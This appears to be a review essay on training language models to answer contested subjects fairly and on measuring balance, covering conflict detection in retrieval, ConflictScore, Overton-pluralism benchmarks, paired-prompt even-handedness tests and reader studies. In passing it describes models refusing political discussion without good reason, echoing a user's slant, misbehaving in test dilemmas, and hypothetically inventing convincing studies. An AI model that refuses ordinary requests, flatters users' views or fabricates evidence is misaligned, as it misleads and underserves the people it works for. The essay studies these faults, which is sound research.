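According to Azar, Anthropic uses the constitution directly in Claude's training, both to produce *synthetic data* (training text written by a model) and to rank responses. For a question about abortion, for example, a developer using this method could have a model draft several answers, rank them by how well they fit the constitution, and train on the ranking. People would still need to write the principles and check samples of the results, but they wouldn't have to write thousands of answers.

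Using one model to write synthetic data and rank answers for training the next makes it easier to cover many subjects, but how the first model interprets "fair" then affects how the next one does. If the first model treats one side's vocabulary as neutral, it may use that vocabulary in the synthetic data and rank answers that contain it more highly. A person who uses the same vocabulary will probably not notice this when checking samples. Reviewers from both sides of the dispute would be more likely to notice it.

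The published results show little about how well character training works. Anthropic reported a high score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own test, but Google's and xAI's models scored slightly higher, and the comparison can't separate the effect of character training from that of the system prompt or other differences between companies. Comparing the same model with and without character training, using no system prompt, would give better evidence.

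### Training a system to notice conflicts

Training a model to give balanced answers doesn't help when the model overlooks a contradiction between what it has learned and a page it has just retrieved. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained component, added to a search-based system, that measures such conflicts and passes the measurements to the model.

They started with facts from Wikidata and used GPT-4o to write three kinds of sentence for each fact: a paraphrase, a contradiction and a sentence on an unrelated subject. They then trained two *encoders*, programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate how similar two sentences are. One encoder learns to recognise sentences about the same thing. The other learns to recognise sentences that agree. For each, training aims to raise the ratio

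Σ e^(similarity/τ) for sentences that should be close / Σ e^(similarity/τ) for all three sentences

where τ controls how sharply the ratio responds to differences in similarity. Suppose the terms come to 8 for the paraphrase, 6 for the contradiction and 1 for the unrelated sentence. The first encoder should place both the paraphrase and the contradiction near the original, since all are about the same subject, and its ratio is already (8 + 6) / 15 = 0.93. The second should keep only the paraphrase close. Its ratio is 8 / 15 = 0.53, and the main way to improve it is to move the contradiction away.

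The system uses both encoders to compare the user's question with the retrieved passage, which gives two numbers. A third number estimates whether the model could answer from stored knowledge alone. A small network turns the three numbers into an extra input, which the model processes together with 20 trained *soft tokens*, adjustable lists of numbers that take the place of words. The model's own parameters don't change. One step in this design is unclear, because a question makes no claim that a passage could contradict.

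The system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for simple prompting and 79.1 for the best rival method. F1 combines the share of real conflicts a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right. When the source was a single Google result, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered ordinary factual questions with 54.8% accuracy using the system, compared with 51.2% using the best rival. On a larger Llama model, the advantage was only 0.2 points.

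Another of the paper's main results is unreliable as published. Ye and colleagues report in the abstract that their method cut by 29.3 points the rate at which misleading passages override a model's correct answer. But in their detailed results, where they mark lower figures as better, the rate rises from 19.5 to 61.9 on one set of questions. They may have reversed the label, since elsewhere they describe a fall in the same measure as damage, but the difference would still be 42.4 points rather than 29.3.

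### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Ye and colleagues also worked out how detection errors affect the final answer. The overall error rate is

(1 − ρ)[(1 − γ)ε + γβ] + ρ[(1 − α)β + αζ]

Here ρ is the share of misleading passages, α is the share of those the detector misses, and γ is the share of sound passages that trigger a false warning. The error rates are ε for a sound passage without a warning, β after any warning, and ζ for a misleading passage without a warning.

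Suppose 20% of passages are misleading, and the conflict detector misses a quarter of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose also that the model answers wrongly 10% of the time when a passage is sound and unflagged, 15% when a passage is flagged, and 60% when the detector misses a misleading passage. The model then gives wrong answers 13.5% of the time overall. Halving the missed conflicts reduces this to 12.3%, while removing every false alarm reduces it only to 13.3%. The researchers therefore stress the need to miss few conflicts.

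That advice fits questions with one correct answer. On contested subjects, a model that wrongly detects a conflict can report a dispute that doesn't exist, as GPT-4 often did in Hou and colleagues' test. A formula that counts only wrong answers leaves out this harm, so a developer who trains a model to mention every conflict it detects needs to count unnecessary doubt as an error too.

A model may be confident because it has read the same disputed claim hundreds of times, so the system's use of confidence could also lead it to ignore a correction. When the estimated chance that the model could answer unaided was below 0.3, the model replaced its own answer with the passage's about 42% of the time. Above 0.7, it did so 4% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model should trust its memory when the estimate is above 0.7. Under that rule, a confident model that had learned from many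 web pages that the 2000 glyphosate review was a sound, independent study would ignore the notice of retraction.

Engineers can see conflicts by inspecting the method's three numbers, which correlate fairly well with human judgements (0.69 on average, over 300 questions), but the user still gets a single answer. To help with disputed reference works, the system would also need training examples in which a warning leads the model to name the two sources and explain why they differ. The contradictions would have to be subtler too, because a sentence that denies a Wikidata fact is much easier to detect than a loaded phrase such as "longstanding pro-life advocate".

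### Whether the habits carry over to new subjects

No developer can train a model on every dispute in an encyclopedia. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the company's rules, partly because training can lag behind rule changes or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and partly because real conversations include far more situations than training can cover. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, it might learn to present two sides whenever a question contains the word "abortion", but not when the question is about a city's disputed name.

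*Deliberative alignment*, a technique that OpenAI considers helpful but incomplete, trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers. In a new dispute, the model could then consult the rule on proportionate attention even if no training example resembled the question. It could still misapply the rule, particularly where the rule is vague about whose acceptance matters.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on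 the test but not on separate audits.

That last finding suggests that a developer who both trains and tests a model for balance on matched political questions may see an excellent score and learn nothing about how the model handles a disputed medical review. Training that explains why attribution and proportion matter may generalise better to other subjects, but Kutasov and colleagues studied misbehaviour in dilemmas, not answers on contested subjects.

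Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less hopeful. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Because he is describing what often happens, this is consistent with the earlier finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training can carry over. A developer should therefore assume that a trained habit is limited to narrow contexts until a test shows otherwise.

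In a small success closer to this subject, Schuster and colleagues' training against repeated claims also worked on types of source it had not included. But the task was still to choose between two tables. Going from a political argument to an encyclopedia's framing of a historical event is a much larger change.

A developer could test whether balanced answering carries over to new topics by keeping whole topics out of the training data. The model might train on abortion, taxation and gun control, then answer questions on the name of Gdańsk, the origin of COVID-19 and whether humans are fundamentally good. The first answer should give the historical names and their dates, the second should weigh the evidence, and the third should give the main positions with their reasons. The test should also include settled questions that sound political, such as whether people are causing the climate to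 warm. If the model answers all of them with two paragraphs of equal length, it has learned only a format. Asking the same questions in several languages, and without the developer's system prompt, would show whether the model behaves the same way outside the developer's usual test conditions.

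## Measuring balance

Researchers have measured the balance of a model's answers by comparing them with the documents the model read, the range of views people hold, the same model's answer to the opposite request, and readers' reactions. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

Under older measures of accuracy, a claim counts as accurate if any retrieved document supports it, even if another contradicts it. In September 2025, Siyi Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It retrieved reliable pages with differing views, then strongly recommended vaccination for everyone, without mentioning medical exceptions such as allergies.

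Their paper *ConflictScore* (June 2026) describes a measure that would catch this. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short, single claims.
2. The model compares each claim with each document separately and marks the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. The tester combines the marks into two scores, ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) and ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R).

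CS-C = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim, and D⁻ is the number that contradict it. Lower is better for both CS-C and CS-R. In the paper's example, an answer makes six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so it gets a perfect score on an older measure. But other documents contradict four of the six claims, so CS-C is 4/6 = 0.67. CS-R, which also reflects how the documents divide on each claim, is 0.38. A claim that one document in ten contradicts adds less to CS-R than a claim that half of them contradict.

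A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, so an answer on a disputed subject can still score well. For example, the claim "Most people should get vaccinated, but some people with severe allergies should not" is partly supported both by pages that recommend vaccination and by pages that list exceptions.

Models are fairly good at marking whether documents conflict over a claim. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93.5% of the time. It missed about 10% of real conflicts and reported a conflict in about 2% of the cases that had none. False alarms were more common on web pages about controversial questions, at 16% for Gemini and 29% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

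Liu and colleagues then tested whether instructions help. They took 100 of the controversial questions that Wan and colleagues had collected and asked three models to write short reports from the conflicting pages. These are the CS-C scores:

| Model | No instruction about conflict | Brief instruction to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
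| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The detailed rules required the models to attribute information, note conflicts and avoid definite claims unless the sources agreed. The rules barely helped GPT-5.4 Mini and made Qwen3 worse than it was with no instruction.

The researchers suspect that the score may be partly responsible for the flat results. A model that follows the rules might write "Page A reports X, while page B reports Y." When the first step splits this sentence in two, each half gives only one side, and both count as conflicted. If that is what happened, the score penalises attribution, and the flat results don't show that the instructions failed. A tester could avoid the problem by keeping the attribution inside each claim, because "page A reports X" is true whatever page B contains.

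The measure was more useful as feedback. The researchers gave four models ten Google results for each question in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give correct and non-misleading answers. They then told each model which of its claims conflicted and let it choose again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1 Mini, which improved least. Telling the models to weigh the evidence, without reporting the conflicts, helped less.

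Where the method found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one case from the study, a model correctly chose the option that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then switched to the wrong option because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was also illegal.

### One bad page among ten

Suppose a user asks whether people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. They can't, and nine of the ten pages that a search returns explain this. The tenth, a travel blog, claims that they can. Here is how two possible answers would score:

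| Answer | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon with the naked eye." | 1 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| "Some sources say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and others say it isn't." | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer makes one claim, which the blog contradicts, so 100% of the answer's claims are in conflict. The useless answer gets a perfect score because every page supports part of it. Training a model to lower this score would train it to produce false balance.

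The fault comes from counting all documents equally. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest giving reliable sources more weight. If the blog counted for a tenth as much as each of the other pages, CS-R would fall to 0.1 / 9.1 ≈ 0.01, but CS-C would stay at 1 unless the tester excluded the blog altogether. In a quick trial, the researchers had a model judge how trustworthy the pages were before it answered again, and accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%. Test designers who used weights would also have to repeat the argument over which sources are reliable. It would be safer to sort the conflicts first, as in Cattan and colleagues' five-class scheme, and apply the score only to real disputes.

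A model can also get a perfect score by leaving out everything disputed. The answer "Glyphosate is a weedkiller that Monsanto began selling in 1974" doesn't contradict any source, but it is no help to someone who asked about cancer. The measure checks only the claims an answer makes, so to find what is missing, a tester needs a separate list of what the answer should cover.

### Comparing an answer with the range of opinion

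For questions of value, the list can come from the public. The *Overton window* is the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes *Overton-pluralistic* models, which give all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score:

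coverage = views that the answer represents / all views in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over a set of questions.

To find the views, the researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions in the study, 15 were political and the rest covered subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, then rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also voted on at least ten statements by other people. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group represented one view. An answer counted as covering a view if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

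One question asked whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the program found six views. Suppose an answer represents only the 61% of people who want stricter laws and the 5% who hold a mixed position. Its coverage is 2/6 = 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the share of people who hold it, which gives 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. If a view counted as covered whenever any of the models represented it, the score would be only 0.69. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that represented only the largest group on each question. However, people who share an opinion don't always agree on whether an answer expresses it, which may make it hard for a large group's ratings to average 4.

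The ranking also depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the 15 political questions, and DeepSeek V3 scored lowest. Newer models have since replaced all eight models, so the method now matters more than the scores.

A high score can reward an answer for including too much. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that testers should pair coverage with a measure of *validity*:

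validity = views in the answer that people actually hold or find defensible / all views in the answer

If people hold six views and an answer describes eight, five of which match theirs, the answer's coverage is 5/6 = 0.83 and its validity is 5/8 = 0.63. An answer that listed every imaginable position would have perfect coverage but very low validity.

The validity of a balance measure depends on who decides which views are defensible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept any view that a significant part of the population shares, which works for gun control because they chose questions that facts alone can't settle. The same rule would require an answer about the age of the Earth to represent people who think it is 6,000 years old. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a poorly chosen range of defensible views leads to false balance.

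Surveys are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for the participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a person's written opinion and some of their ratings, then predicted how they would rate another answer. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

The main evidence for the automated version is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but this figure overstates how well the two agree. In each run, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model and kept those of the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. Ranking all eight models by the paper's predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in Gemini's predictions but second from last in the human ratings.

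The meaning of a score also depends on the judge's instructions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the benchmark but instructs the judge to check whether an answer includes a person's perspective, rather than whether that person would feel represented. An answer that mentions a view in half a sentence might pass the new test and fail the old one, so scores from the two aren't comparable.

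### Comparing answers to opposite requests

Anthropic's test compares a model's responses to paired prompts, so it needs no survey. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay supporting a wealth tax and one opposing it. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering nine types of task.

A Claude model grades the answers on three properties. *Even-handedness* means both sides get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. *Opposing perspectives* means an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a caveat. *Refusals* are answers in which the tested model declines to help.

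When the company published the first comparison in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in February, gives all three measures for five of its models:

| Model | Opposing perspectives | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
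| Opus 4.6 | 44.6% | 98.2% | 4.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 88.4% | 4.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 40.5% | 96.2% | 3.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% | 98.4% | 4.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% |

The first two columns measure different things. Sonnet 4.6 treated opposite requests most alike but mentioned the other side in fewer than a third of its answers. Leaving out the other side may be fine when a user wants a one-sided essay, but someone who asks an ordinary question from one side's point of view would benefit from hearing the other.

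In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Its refusal rate of 4.7% was the lowest of the three, although Sonnet 4.6's rate was 4.5% in the February system card. Anthropic had changed how it grades unusual output formats, which shifted the older models' results. A difference of a point or two between system cards may therefore reflect the change in grading.

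The best models score so close to 100% that the test can now barely distinguish them. The published figures also come from models running with Anthropic's public system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, so a product without it may score lower. Anthropic encourages other developers to adopt the same wording.

### When graders disagree

Claude grades Claude's answers in this test, so it may favor its own habits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one answer was polite and neutral but only observed that the issue was complex instead of doing the task. In others, both answers helped but one was clearer and more persuasive.

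Claude's standard is better here, because a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about complexity has received less help than a user who asks for the opposing argument and gets one. But the graders applied the same written instructions differently, as Vlahos and colleagues' four models did with encyclopedia articles. Llama 4's low score partly reflects how heavily the grader weighs substance.

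OpenAI's own test, which it described in October 2025, looks for faults in single answers. It asks about each topic in wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and grades the answers on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without a good reason
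- declining to discuss a political subject without a good reason

Paired prompts can miss the second fault, because a model that flatters conservative and liberal users equally is still even-handed.

Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being opaque, covering only the American left–right divide and including no human ratings. The first criticism is too harsh on Anthropic, which has published its prompts and code for others to run. The other two are justified. A score that one model gives another shows little about whether people on either side would call the answers fair.

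### What equal treatment leaves out

None of these comparisons between opposite requests tests accuracy. Suppose one user asks for the case that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, and another asks for the case that it doesn't. A model that invents three convincing studies for each user treats them alike but misleads them both. It would still score better than a model that cites the only real studies available, five for one side and two for the other.

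The test can also penalise a model for correctly answering the two sides differently on a settled question, such as whether people are warming the climate. Testers should therefore keep pairs on such questions out of the even-handedness score or grade them for accuracy. For open questions of fact, testers have to compare the answers with the evidence and check calibration separately.

### Asking readers

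A tester can also ask readers whether answers are slanted. In *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluation*, Westwood and colleagues had people compare models' answers and judge whether they favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to the summary in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), participants saw a leftward slant in various models' answers and preferred more neutral ones.

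Perceived slant is worth measuring because people stop using a source they think is biased. But it is a poor test of whether an answer is right, since a reader with strong opinions may see a fair answer as hostile.

An answer can also seem neutral because it contains little. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with Westwood's neutrality scores for seven models on the same 15 questions. Readers tended to find models more slanted when those models represented more views, with a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage. o4-mini covered the most views, yet Westwood's participants had rated it the second most slanted. The researchers suggest a trade-off between neutrality and coverage. With only seven models, though, chance would produce a correlation of this size fairly often, so the trade-off is plausible but needs a larger test.

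Stray and colleagues' definition of neutrality deals with the empty answer. An answer is neutral, on their account, if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if the two sides approve of it equally. They converted people's ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). These are averages over 20 issues:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
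|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to balance | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced ones each had a gap of 0.01 between how much liberals and conservatives liked them. But both groups liked GPT's balanced answers more, and a test that measured only the gap would miss this. Grok's average also doesn't show how much the gap varied by issue. Liberals liked its answers on abortion more than conservatives did, while conservatives liked its answers on deportation more.

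The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. It did worst on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower than for an answer on their own side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The researchers attributed such drops to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

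That participant might have been objecting to false balance, or might just have disliked hearing the other view. An approval score doesn't distinguish between these. The researchers used only questions of value, where dislike of the other view is the more likely explanation. On questions of fact, an objection to false balance would often be the right explanation. The researchers expect that an answer has to be factual to win approval from opposing sides, but haven't tested this.

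The wording of the question also affected approval. Stray and colleagues took their prompts from real Reddit posts, and people approved less of answers to charged questions than of answers to neutral ones. Tests that use only neutral wording therefore probably make models look better than they are in everyday use.

### Whether a summary moves opinions

A reader can approve of an answer and still come away with a different opinion. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* by comparing summaries from Wikipedia with summaries by GPT-4o. They had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike of 65,000 workers and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Readers were randomly assigned either Wikipedia's summaries or GPT-4o's, which came in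 ordinary, liberal and conservative versions. The researchers kept all the versions factually accurate, so only the framing differed.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
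| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries shifted readers' opinions half as much as the summaries with a deliberate liberal framing. A shift of a tenth of a point is small for one reader, but very many people learn history from chatbots.

The result for the ordinary summaries is less secure than it looks, because the researchers found no significant effect when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect within these groups. The result for the liberal framing is much more secure because it appeared in all three groups.

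The experiment covered two events, both protests, and one model that newer ones have replaced. Its baseline was Wikipedia, which has its own leanings, so the experiment shows that the two texts affected readers differently but not which text was fairer. A Wikipedia article that understated the strikers' case would have produced the same gap.

In an earlier study, *Generating the Past*, the same team (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI-generated summaries did better on a test of the facts than people who read Wikipedia articles. If both results hold, a summary can teach readers more and also shift their opinions, so a tester who checks only what readers learned will miss the shift.

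### A proposed test: change only the article

None of these methods isolates the effect of a contested source. If an answer leans one way, the cause could be the article, the model's training or the wording of the question. The test proposed below would separate these causes, but nobody has run it in this form.

The tester takes two versions of a Wikipedia article from its edit history, A and B, which differ only in one disputed passage. The model gets one version, with search turned off, and everything else stays the same: the question, the instructions and any other documents. The tester asks several times with each version, because a model's answers vary anyway, and records four things:

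| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Facts | List the claims that appear with only one version, and check them against original sources |
| Weight | Measure the share of the answer that each view gets, and note which comes first |
| Confidence | Ask people who see only the answer how likely it makes the main claim sound |
| Attribution | Count the share of disputed claims for which the answer names who holds them |

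For weight, confidence and attribution, the effect of the article is

average difference between an A answer and a B answer − average difference between two answers from the same version

If confidence differs by 18 points between versions and by 6 points between repeated answers to the same version, the article accounts for the other 12 points.

Some edits to an article should have no effect on a model's answer, and others should have a large effect. An edit that only replaces "opponent of abortion" with "longstanding pro-life advocate" should leave the answer unchanged, but one that updates the number of visitors to the International Space Station from 244 to 279 should change the figure the model gives. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that ignored the article would get a perfect score on the first kind alone.

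Suppose version A of the glyphosate article cites the 2000 review without comment, and version B adds the retraction and the evidence of ghostwriting. A good answer based on version B would mention the retraction if it mentioned the review. But the model should be almost equally confident with either version that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, because European regulators relied mainly on the original studies.

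Someone has to decide in advance which changes each edit justifies, and that decision could be slanted. The tester could ask people from both sides of the dispute and drop any edit they disagree about. This would leave out some of the hardest cases, perhaps including the opening of the "Gaza genocide" article, but the remaining results would be easier to defend.

The test needs no new model, so it takes little compute compared with the training experiment that would randomise article versions before pretraining. If the effects of 200 edits have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20/√200 ≈ 1.4 points, which is precise enough to compare two models, or the same model with and without a new system prompt. A second run with search turned on would show whether the model looks for other sources when given a slanted version.
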